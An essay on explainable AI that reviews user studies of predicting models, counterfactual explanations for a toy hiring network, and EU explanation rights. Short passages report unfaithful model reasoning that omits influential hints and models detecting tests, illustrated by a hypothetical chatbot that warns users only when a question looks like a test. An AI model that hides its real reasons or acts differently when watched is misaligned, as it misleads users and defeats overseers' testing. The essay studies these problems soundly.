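Seeing the weights did not help people catch mistakes either. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it badly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who saw the weights, including the $350,000 figure, stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who did not. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers had distracted them from the odd combination of rooms. In a later experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note marked the unusual apartments.

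These results count against the view that more technical detail always helps. They give only limited support to the view that people can do without it, because this black box was easy to predict. Anyone who knows that large apartments cost more can guess roughly what a weighted sum will do. The toy network's scores are harder to guess because they rise with experience and then fall. The results also show that predicting a model's output and noticing when it is wrong are different abilities, since the people who were best at predicting the output were no better than others at noticing errors.

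An explanation can be hard to understand even when it leaves out how the system computed its answer. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) studied people who made loan decisions with an AI system's help. Some received counterfactual explanations, which state what change in an application would have changed the outcome, but not how the system computed it. These explanations lowered people's understanding of the interface, including the information about the AI.

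### Learning where a machine fails

An employer that wants to rely on a network needs to know where it goes wrong. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether people can learn this from experience. In their game, a machine named Marvin says whether objects on an assembly line are defective. The player has no way to judge the objects herself. She can accept Marvin's recommendation, which earns 4 cents if he is right and costs 16 cents if he is wrong, or press a button that finds the correct answer but earns nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting his recommendation earns on average

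4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents,

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.8. To do well, the player has to learn which objects Marvin gets wrong. Nobody tells her how he works, but she sees after every round whether her choice paid off.

When Marvin's errors followed a simple rule, players gradually learned it. In one player's game, Marvin failed on small circles. After a costly mistake, she learned to overrule Marvin on small red circles, but she then wrongly trusted it on small blue ones. It took her roughly 45 rounds to realise that the colour did not matter. Players did worse when the rule had two parts, such as "red squares and small circles", or when the objects had more features.

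Irregular errors were much harder. In one version, Marvin was wrong about 85 per cent of the objects that fitted the rule and 15 per cent of the rest. The share of players who made the better choice hardly improved and stayed close to half. They may have understood more than this suggests, because accepting a recommendation about an object outside the rule earned an average of only

4 × 0.85 − 16 × 0.15 = 1 cent.

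A player who knew the rule but strongly disliked losing 16 cents might still have pressed the button. Even so, the result is discouraging for anyone who works with a real network, because its errors are unlikely to follow a rule as simple as "small circles".

The players who succeeded knew where Marvin failed but not why, like the recruiter with the printed list. So people can learn a system's limits without an explanation of it, at least when the limits are simple and every mistake is visible. Many mistakes in hiring stay hidden. Bansal and colleagues also hired only 25 people for each version of the experiment and dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove those who were not trying, so the results describe the better players.

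Seven years later, *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI errors. Results from one game therefore support only tentative conclusions.

### From one answer to the next

People who use a chatbot often have to judge it from a few answers. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of these judgments, using questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Participants usually kept their estimates when the questions were paired at random. Their revisions were consistent enough for the researchers to train a small language model to predict them.

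Vafa and colleagues then used this small model to estimate what people would expect of eight larger ones, and compared those expectations with the larger models' answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, expectations fitted GPT-4 best, with a score of 0.569 out of 1. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last, with 0.379. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence in capable models. People see such a model answer one question well and trust it with others that it gets wrong. Another large model, for example, solved a problem about household saving and then failed at simple arithmetic.

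The finding about high stakes is weaker than it seems. The best model in that comparison scored only 0.392, so the gap was tiny, and the expectations were estimates from a fitted model, not the beliefs of people who had used GPT-4. All eight models are also old now. The individual examples are more persuasive because they show how people reason. For example, someone who can do economics can nearly always add, so we expect the same of a machine.

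### Expecting a machine to choose as we would

People make a similar mistake about what a chatbot will choose. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2025) asked 300 people to make nine decisions about money, such as how much of a sum to bet or give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, made on behalf of a human user. Participants saw the model's instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent.

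| Decision | People's average choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate. In every decision, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choice was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also expected GPT-4o's choices to resemble their own. In the second decision, for every 10 more tokens participants gave away, they predicted on average that GPT-4o would give about 3.5 more.

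People who had used such models more did not predict any better. In a second experiment, another 300 people predicted the choices of other participants and were considerably more accurate. They gave away 20 tokens on average and predicted that others would give away 24.

This is a problem for predicting chatbots with the intentional stance. Dennett's method requires us to work out which aims to attribute to the system, and these participants seem to have attributed their own. A description of the model's character might not have helped. Someone who saw GPT-4o give away half its tokens would probably call it generous, and would then be surprised that it cooperated only a tenth of the time.

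The experiment by He and colleagues tests what people expect before they have watched a model make such decisions. A participant who had seen a hundred of GPT-4o's bets might have predicted the next one quite well. The model also had to give its choice immediately, without reasoning first, which is not how people usually encounter chatbots.

The intentional stance may work better with more capable models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether one inferred belief could predict a language model's choices across different instructions and subjects. Predictions for the more capable models carried over better to situations that the researchers had not used to infer the belief. Because a statistical procedure made these predictions, the result suggests that there is a pattern people could find, but it doesn't show that people do find it.

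### Feeling that one understands

Asking people whether they understand a system is a poor substitute for testing them. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people were confident they knew how a bicycle or a zip works until they had to explain it in detail. It also describes an explainable AI study by Chromik and colleagues, in which people who had read explanations of a model felt they understood it but did badly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

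In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" The volunteers predicted its answers to altered versions of the questions, first without and then with GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. With the explanations, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a 1-to-5 scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent.

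Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but a gain of two percentage points on about 700 predictions could easily be chance. The increase in confidence is much less likely to be. Some kinds of question were also far harder than others. When the altered question reversed an assumption in the original, people with the explanation were right only 40 per cent of the time, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

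The volunteers' comments suggest that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition the explanation had never mentioned. Sometimes an explanation misled people. One compared mail carriers with workers in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would count police officers as being in danger. The comparison sounded relevant but did not determine the model's answer.

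Studies that record only people's impressions would miss all this. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), for example, explanations written by a language model raised people's ratings of how well they understood an AI system's decisions and how much they trusted it. Those ratings may be accurate, but high ratings alone don't establish that, because Hong and Roth's volunteers would have given them too.

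People can also misread a true explanation. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) warns that users may draw unwarranted conclusions about what an explanation leaves out. For example, the applicant with nine years of experience would do this if she told a friend with four years to shorten his CV.

### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use models in place of human participants. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains two models of the same design as the original to predict its outputs, one with explanations and one without. It uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people, because earlier work found a positive correlation between such scores and people's own judgements of usefulness.

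Hong and Roth's results give reason for caution about using language models as stand-ins for people. The two researchers also had language models predict the answers, on a larger set of questions, and explanations raised the models' accuracy by roughly 15 to 30 percentage points on average. On the questions that people also answered, the stand-in agreed with them about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that a language model can ignore the explanation, for instance by answering the question itself and predicting that the other model will give the same answer.

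The same problem affects other research that replaces human participants with language models. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of 53 such studies found only one that compared a language model's predictions for new scenarios with people's predictions. An explanation that helps one language model predict another may not help people, such as job applicants.

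### Better decisions or more agreement

People also need to decide when to follow a system's advice, and explanations do not always help. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2021 study by Bansal and others with over 1,500 participants. People who received an explanation with each recommendation were more likely to accept it, even when it was wrong. The review also reports that rule-based and example-based explanations led people to follow a system more often without significantly improving their results.

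Suppose a recruiter checks 100 yes-or-no recommendations from a network, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, she accepts 70 of the right ones and overrules 10 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 70 + 10 = 80 good decisions. With explanations, she accepts 76 of the right ones and overrules 4 of the wrong ones, which again makes 76 + 4 = 80 good decisions. She now follows the network 92 times instead of 80, but she decides no better than before because she accepts six more wrong recommendations as well as six more right ones.

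Some explanations do improve decisions. The radiologists whom Hatherley and colleagues describe became more accurate when the system highlighted parts of an image. A radiologist can check a highlighted spot for a lesion, but a recruiter told that "this applicant lacks leadership experience" may only be able to judge whether that sounds sensible. This difference could explain why some explanations improve decisions while others only make people more likely to agree with the system, though these studies do not test it directly.

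### Reasons in the model's own words

A language model can describe its reasoning in plain words when a user asks, so the user doesn't need a surrogate model or an engineer. This seems to be the kind of non-technical explanation that Khalili wants.

A model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. If a model changes its answer to match a hint, the hint influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning should mention the hint. The models did so in fewer than half of these cases, so someone who read only the stated reasoning would usually not have known that the hint mattered.

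People can also check stated reasons against later behaviour. Suppose a chatbot recommends rejecting an applicant because she has no driving licence, then recommends hiring an otherwise identical applicant who also has no licence. The missing licence cannot fully explain the rejection. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports that Chen and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in 2024 when they altered questions whose answers models had explained.

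An incomplete account of a system may still help people predict what it will do. If a chatbot nearly always rejects applicants without a licence, knowing this helps people predict its decisions, whether or not the missing licence causes the rejections. Hong and Roth similarly distinguish an explanation's usefulness from its faithfulness to the model's processing. But such an account won't help an applicant dispute her rejection if the real reason was a recruiter's note hinting that he disliked her.

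### When a model recognises a test

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that some models can detect when they are being tested. This finding weakens any understanding that people have built by watching what a model does in tests.

Suppose a chatbot always warns users about dangerous doses of a medicine when a question looks like a test, but does so in only half of its ordinary conversations. A tester who asks 1,000 test-like questions will see 1,000 warnings. She can then perfectly predict the results of the next 1,000 tests, but if she expects the same warnings in ordinary conversations, where users might get hurt, she will be wrong about half of them.

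Asking more questions of the same kind would only make the tester more confident. The employer whose test included few applicants who trained abroad could solve its problem by adding more of them, but the tester already has plenty of questions about medicines. She has to make her questions look like ordinary ones or study records of real conversations. Using records avoids the problem, but they may contain too few dangerous situations for her to learn much about them.

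A technical explanation of what a model computes differently when it recognises a test could give researchers some evidence, unavailable from observation, about how it behaves when nobody is testing it. Those who think it is enough to understand a model's behaviour have to assume that the behaviour people have seen is representative of the rest.

### Which systems, and which people

The most encouraging results come from systems with few features and regular errors, when people get immediate feedback. The toy hiring network meets the first two conditions, so a recruiter could probably learn to predict its scores from examples alone. The studies here provide no comparable evidence for a hiring network with thousands of inputs. The chatbot experiments cover yes-or-no questions, exam questions and small bets, not the long conversations in which people ask for advice about their health or marriage.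 GPT-4 and GPT-4o are also several generations old, and newer models may be easier or harder to predict.

Most of the participants were members of the public who spent less than an hour on a task they had never done before. Their results are reasonable evidence about job applicants, who encounter a network once and cannot practise, but poor evidence about practised users such as the careers adviser or Beisbart's weather scientist. Lenhard and Stuart base their case on practised users, whom none of these experiments tested.

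## How should explanation methods be designed if understanding need not be technical?

The employer has decided not to send the applicant who scored 0.52 the network's weights, but it still has to choose what to put in its letter to her. The philosophers who think she can do without technical detail would disagree about what the letter should say.

### Consequences, practice and simplification

Khalili's proposal implies that the letter should state the consequences for the applicant's plans, with reasons. For example, the employer could tell her that she can apply again in a year and that a certificate would have got her an interview.

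If understanding consists in skill, as Stuart and Lenhard think it can, a user needs a copy of the network to practise on rather than a written explanation. The practice should give immediate feedback and include cases varied enough to show the user when a habit stops working.

Based on Fleisher's defence of surrogates, the employer could send her a simplified rule. The employer would first have to test the rule against the network, and then tell her where it fails.

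These requirements conflict. A message about consequences should be short and personal, but a simplification gets longer with every limit the employer adds. This year, the applicant needs to know that another year of experience would have been enough. The drop in scores after six years matters only if she stays in the field and applies again later, but in that case it matters a great deal.

Practising on a copy of the network creates a different problem, because she may learn to leave jobs off her CV, as the careers adviser did. If many applicants do this, the scores become a worse guide to who can do the job, and the employer will probably retrain the network, so what the applicants learned will stop working. An employer that only states consequences has less of this problem, but it can hide more from people with grounds for complaint.

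### What should the reader be able to do?

Some researchers in explainable AI would settle these conflicts by asking what each person has to be able to do. They want a concept of understanding that meets four criteria. It should make sense across the disciplines that study explanation, cover the different needs of different people, lend itself to experiments, and show how understanding contributes to aims such as fairness. They argue that abilities meet all four, and they sort the relevant ones into six groups:

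1. Recognising what an output means, for instance that 0.52 is a score and falls below the cut-off.
2. Assessing whether an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate or too likely to be.
3. Predicting roughly what the system will do with a given input.
4. Intervening on the input or the system to get a desired result.
5. Explaining what caused an output, or how the system's parts work together.
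6. Designing a system, by specifying what components it needs and how they will do the job.

The researchers arrange these abilities in a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. The order only tends to hold, since an engineer may be able to explain a score without knowing enough about the job to assess it. Training a neural network does not count as designing one by their definition, because its makers do not specify how it works.

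The list helps show why developers and applicants need different explanations. An applicant who suspects discrimination has to assess whether her age or sex influenced her score. If she only wants to do better next time, she has to predict the network's response and intervene on her own application. An outside auditor has to assess the network's record across groups and predict whether it will stay fair. A developer who finds a fault has to intervene on the network itself, and may need to know which of its components produce the fault, information that would be useless to the applicant.

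The philosopher Maya Krishnan objects that interpretability more plausibly produces abilities than consists in them. People can also seem to have an ability without understanding anything, like a recruiter who repeats an explanation she does not follow. The researchers reply that repeating an explanation or making a lucky guess does not count as explaining or predicting. Experimenters can detect both by asking people to rephrase an explanation or to predict a range of new cases. The researchers concede that, on a demanding philosophical account, abilities may be only fallible signs of understanding.

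This concession changes little for a designer, who can only check what people do, but it means the checks have to be good. The recruiter who predicted scores from applicants' ages would have passed most tests until a 45-year-old with six years of experience applied.

Krishnan also thinks researchers should skip understanding and work directly on aims such as fairness. But even if the network is fair, the applicant needs some way to find that out.

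### "Understandable" instead of "explainable"

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez recommends dropping the word "explainable". He is replying to Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued in 2021 that a neural network is as explainable as anything else, however complex. On one traditional theory, a scientist explains an event by deducing it from laws and particular facts, as an astronomer deduces an eclipse. Erasmus and colleagues think one can explain a network's output the same way, by deducing it from all the network's weights and the details of the input.

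Páez objects that nobody could see from this list how the features of the input relate to the output. He adds that a network's weights are a long series of particular facts about one custom-made object, very unlike a law of nature. He also claims that nobody can verify which weights produced an output, because many sets of weights fit the training data equally well. This last objection is weak, because the developers can read the weights in the network's own file. But his objection about the list is enough on its own. An applicant who received the full deduction would have a valid argument for the score of 0.52 but would not know what to do about it.

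He prefers the label "understandable AI" and judges understanding by how successfully a person uses what she knows about the system. She may be able to work out what would have happened if things had been different, or to fix, improve, profit from or game the system. The standard varies with the person. Scientists may need a detailed map of causes, whereas others may need only a decision tree with few branches that is "causal enough" for their purposes.

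The most useful part of the proposal is that it would require developers to show that somebody had used their method successfully. Developers often do not try to show this now. Páez cites a survey by Keane and colleagues of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, and only 36 of those papers included a study with users.

Successful use is a problematic goal for explanation methods when people's interests differ. On Páez's account, an applicant who games the network shows that she understands it, but the employer would not want the developer to help her do that.

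### One applicant, four messages

Khalili mentions four styles of explanation from a study by Reuben Binns and colleagues. An input-influence explanation lists the features of a case and how much each counted for or against the person. A demographic explanation gives the results of other people in the same groups as the person, such as the same age group. A case-based explanation describes a similar case from the training data. A sensitivity-based explanation states what change in the input would have changed the decision.

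To compare them, suppose the toy network has two more inputs: whether the applicant has a professional certificate, and her mark out of 10 in a skills test. The score is now

score = 0.20 + 0.10 × (first neuron) − 0.15 × (second neuron) + 0.10 × (certificate) + 0.02 × (test mark),

where "certificate" is 1 for people who have one and 0 for everyone else. As before, the first neuron counts years of experience beyond two and the second counts years beyond six. The applicant is 44 and changed careers at forty. She has four years of experience, no certificate and a test mark of 6, so her score is

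0.20 + 0.20 − 0 + 0 + 0.12 = 0.52.

The employer could send her any of these messages. The figures in the demographic one are invented.

| Style | Message |
|---|---|
| Input influence | "A typical applicant has five years of experience, a certificate and a test mark of 5, and scores 0.70. Compared with that, you lost 0.10 for experience, lost 0.10 for having no certificate, and gained 0.02 for your test mark." |
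| Demographic | "Last year we invited 30 per cent of applicants in their forties and 45 per cent of all applicants." |
| Case-based | "The training example most like you had four years of experience, no certificate and a test mark of 7. That person was not invited." |
| Sensitivity-based | "We would have invited you if you had had five years of experience." |

She learns the most about what counted from the input-influence message. She can see that her test mark was not the problem, and she can estimate how much a certificate would add to her score. But the figures depend on whom the employer compares her with. If the comparison had been with someone who had nine years of experience, a certificate and a mark of 5, who scores 0.65, she would have lost only 0.05 for experience.

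The demographic message can't help her plan, since she can't become younger, but it is the only one of the four that might make her suspect that older applicants do badly. The network does not use age, but older applicants are more likely to have long careers, and the fall in scores after six years could account for the difference. She would need more evidence to show this, but she would know to investigate.

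The case-based message lets her check whether the employer treated someone like her the same way. But she does not learn which shared features mattered, so she can predict little about people who differ from them both.

The sensitivity-based message is the easiest to act on. She can work for another year and apply again.

### Which change should the employer mention?

Khalili mentions the driver who did too much of her driving at night and another who would have qualified for the cheapest insurance by averaging 700 miles a month or less. The same person could fit both descriptions.

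The applicant is in this position too. Either a fifth year of experience or a certificate would have raised her score to 0.62, and a perfect mark of 10 in the test would have raised it to exactly 0.60. Various combinations would also have worked, such as a certificate and a slightly lower test mark.

Software that generates such statements usually looks for the smallest change, but someone has to decide how to measure it. Suppose experience ranges from 2 to 12 years. If one measures each change as a share of the possible range, an extra year is a tenth, four more marks are four tenths, and the certificate is the whole range, so the software mentions experience. If one measures by time and the certificate takes three months to earn, the software mentions the certificate. Páez says there is no principled way to choose the measure. He adds that many methods change one feature and hold the rest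 fixed, although features often affect one another. An applicant who works another year may well improve her test mark too.

The choice of message can also steer people. An employer that sells training courses has a reason to mention the certificate, while one that knows many good applicants cannot afford the course has a reason to mention only experience. Both messages are true, so checking them against the network would not reveal the employer's motive.

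A partial remedy is to list every change that would have been enough. This works for three features, but a system with 20 yes-or-no features has 190 possible pairs of changes, which is more than an applicant would want to read. The employer could instead ask the applicant which features she can change and search only among those. It could also publish its rule for choosing which changes to report, so that an auditor can check whether the employer follows it.

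A deeper disagreement concerns what such messages are for. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed an influential method for generating them, and wanted to help people act "rather than merely understand". Páez replies that someone who receives only a counterfactual knows how to change the output but not why it changes. This slightly overstates the problem, since the applicant does learn one reason for her rejection, but she does not learn how it fits with the others, which limits what she can predict. Páez describes an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which counterfactuals alone did not help people identify the decisive factor or predict the system's advice. Rules helped them identify the factor but not predict the advice.

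Páez also quotes the philosopher Stefan Buijsman, who concludes that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalisation. The employer could supply the generalisation: "Each year of experience up to six raises the score, and each year after that lowers it." This replaces a message about one person with a simplification that the employer can test.

### Testing the messages

The employer could test which message helps people predict the network's decisions by recruiting 500 volunteers and dividing them at random into five groups of 100. All of them see the applicant's details, her score and the cut-off. One group sees nothing else, and each of the other groups also reads a different one of the four messages. Everyone then predicts whether the network would invite each of eight new applicants. The employer can get the right answers by running the network on these applicants.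 The network would invite four of the eight, so someone who gives the same answer every time gets half of them right.

The table shows the eight cases and the predictions of two imaginary readers who take their messages literally. One read the input-influence message and assumes that every year adds 0.10, a certificate adds 0.10 and every mark adds 0.02. The other read the sensitivity-based message and expects the network to invite everyone with at least five years of experience and nobody else.

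| Years | Certificate | Test mark | Score | Invited? | Input-influence reader | Sensitivity-based reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | no | 6 | 0.62 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | 6 | 0.62 | yes | yes | no |
| 4 | no | 10 | 0.60 | yes | yes | no |
| 8 | no | 6 | 0.62 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | 8 | 0.56 | no | no | no |
| 3 | yes | 6 | 0.52 | no | no | no |
| 10 | no | 6 | 0.52 | no | yes | yes |
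| 11 | no | 8 | 0.51 | no | yes | yes |

The reader with the input-influence message gets six right, and the reader with the sensitivity-based message gets four, which is no better than guessing. If the employer had mentioned the certificate instead, a reader who expected only people with certificates to pass would also have got four. Someone with the case-based message might recognise that the applicant with four years and a mark of 8 is similar to the rejected example and guess the other seven, getting 4.5 right on average. The demographic message doesn't help, because the volunteers don't know anyone's age.

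Real people will not follow these rules exactly, and many will suspect that a certificate helps, whatever message they read. The employer therefore needs to test volunteers because it cannot calculate the results. It also needs enough volunteers to distinguish a real difference from chance. If people guess, their scores on eight cases typically vary by about 1.4 either side of four. With 100 people in each group, a difference of less than about 0.4 between two averages could easily be chance.

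Suppose people who read the input-influence message predict six of the eight decisions correctly on average, and people with no message predict four. The employer can conclude that this message helps people predict this network's decisions, but only for cases like these eight. If the employer had left out the three applicants with more than six years of experience, someone who took the message literally would have predicted the other five decisions correctly. An employer could therefore make a misleading message look excellent by choosing convenient cases. The employer should report the results for long careers separately or let someone else pick the cases.

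A good score would not show that the message gives the true reasons, or that readers could improve an application or detect unfairness. Those two abilities need their own tests. To test intervening, the employer could ask volunteers to get a rejected applicant to 0.60 with the least effort, and the sensitivity-based message might do very well. To test assessing, the employer could ask volunteers whether the network puts any group at a disadvantage. Only those who had read the demographic message would have any indication that it does, so that message might do best on this test even though it did worst at prediction.

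These tasks would reveal little about what a developer needs. A better test for developers is to put a known fault in the network and see whether an explanation helps them find and repair it.

### Letting people ask again

A letter answers one question, and the applicant may have others. Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue in an article for Warwick Business School that people should question AI systems much as they question one another. We manage without inspecting other people's neurons by asking for their reasons, challenging them and noticing contradictions.

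Chater and Myers suggest asking a system how its answer would change under a different assumption, asking it to justify what it says, comparing its answers to related questions, checking that it stays coherent over a long exchange, and cross-examining it when it contradicts itself. Safety researchers already do much of this before a system is released, and Chater and Myers think users should continue afterwards.

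They accept that a language model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but reply that the same is often true of people, much as Peters argued about scientists. In their view, human conversation works because people test each other's reasons rather than taking them at face value. They admit that people also rely on having similar minds, and that a system could pass every check while deceiving its users. Consistency alone doesn't show that a system's reasons are real, since a chatbot could give the same false reason every time it rejected someone.

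The hiring network cannot hold a conversation, but an applicant can still probe it by submitting trial applications. If she keeps everything else the same and tries from four to nine years of experience, she gets

0.52, 0.62, 0.72, 0.67, 0.62, 0.57.

She learns that one more year would be enough and that by nine years she would be below the cut-off again. She could not have learned this from the input-influence message or the sensitivity-based one. She also chooses the changes herself, so the employer has less opportunity to steer her.

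Probing also has drawbacks. The applicant has to think of the right questions, and someone who never tries a long career will never discover the fall in score. The employer may also worry that people will use the tool to game the network or that a competitor will use it to make a copy. The employer could limit each applicant to 20 trials and begin with a few examples that show the most surprising features of the scores. If it adds a chatbot to answer questions about the network, the chatbot has to run the network each time, because otherwise the applicant gets only the chatbot's guess about what the network would do.

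Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026), in *Emergent, not Immanent*, propose interfaces that show several explanations side by side, let people return to earlier ones, and leave conflicts between them visible. They propose this because they think explanations emerge from the model, the method and the person together, rather than lying hidden inside the model until somebody finds them. They imagine a musician who uses three methods to study a program that generates music. The methods give conflicting answers about whether a passage for strings is melody, accompaniment or background texture, and the musician may revise her own concepts as a result.

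They have not tested these ideas with users, but the musician's case is appealing because there may be no single right answer. The applicant's case is different because she can test explanations on the network. If one method mentions her experience and another mentions the certificate, she can try both changes and find that both would have worked. If a method indicates that she missed the interview because of her test mark of 6, but a mark of 7 or 8 would not have helped, she should want to know that too. An employer can show her more than one explanation and still hold that there is a fact about why she scored 0.52.

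### What European law requires

The Court of Justice of the European Union also considered whether technical detail is enough in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman in Austria a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-assessment company, found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she received even suggested that her credit was good.

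An expert appointed by that court thought the company should disclose, among other things, its mathematical formula and the value it had given her for each factor. But the Court of Justice ruled that under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the woman's data, so that she can understand which data it used. It must do this even if the process is complex. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it has to give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

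The judges reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The ruling supports Khalili on technical detail, but it still requires an explanation. An employer could not comply by giving applicants a practice tool without reasons, however skilled they became.

The words "actually applied" set a demanding standard for opaque systems. A surrogate that predicts a network's decisions from the wrong features would not describe the principles that the network applied. The court did suggest that, for this kind of profiling, the Austrian judges could accept information about how far a change in the woman's data would have changed the result. This is close to a sensitivity-based explanation. But a single sentence about a fifth year of experience might not be enough for the job applicant, because she would not learn that the network also used her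 test mark and her lack of a certificate. The employer would do better to write something like this:

"Our network uses your years of experience, your test mark and whether you have a certificate. You scored 0.52 and needed 0.60. One more year of experience, a certificate or a test mark of 10 would have been enough. Experience beyond six years lowers the score."

The GDPR right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and affect people significantly. The regulation gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. If a recruiter considers the score but makes the decision herself, the applicant may have to rely on Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, which lets people ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Article 86 covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk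 systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and she must consider its impact harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use such systems, confirms that the right extends to decisions in which a human takes part.

It is less clear when applicants can use it. The guide, written before the EU amended the Act in July 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as Article 86's start date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the Act became generally applicable that day. However, the amendments postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for classifying systems used in employment as high-risk. Article 86 is not in the postponed chapter, so it seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and an employer could argue that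 its network is not legally high-risk until the classification rules apply.

Once the applicant can rely on Article 86, she will be able to ask whether a recruiter read her application or simply followed the score. She cannot learn this from any of the four messages.
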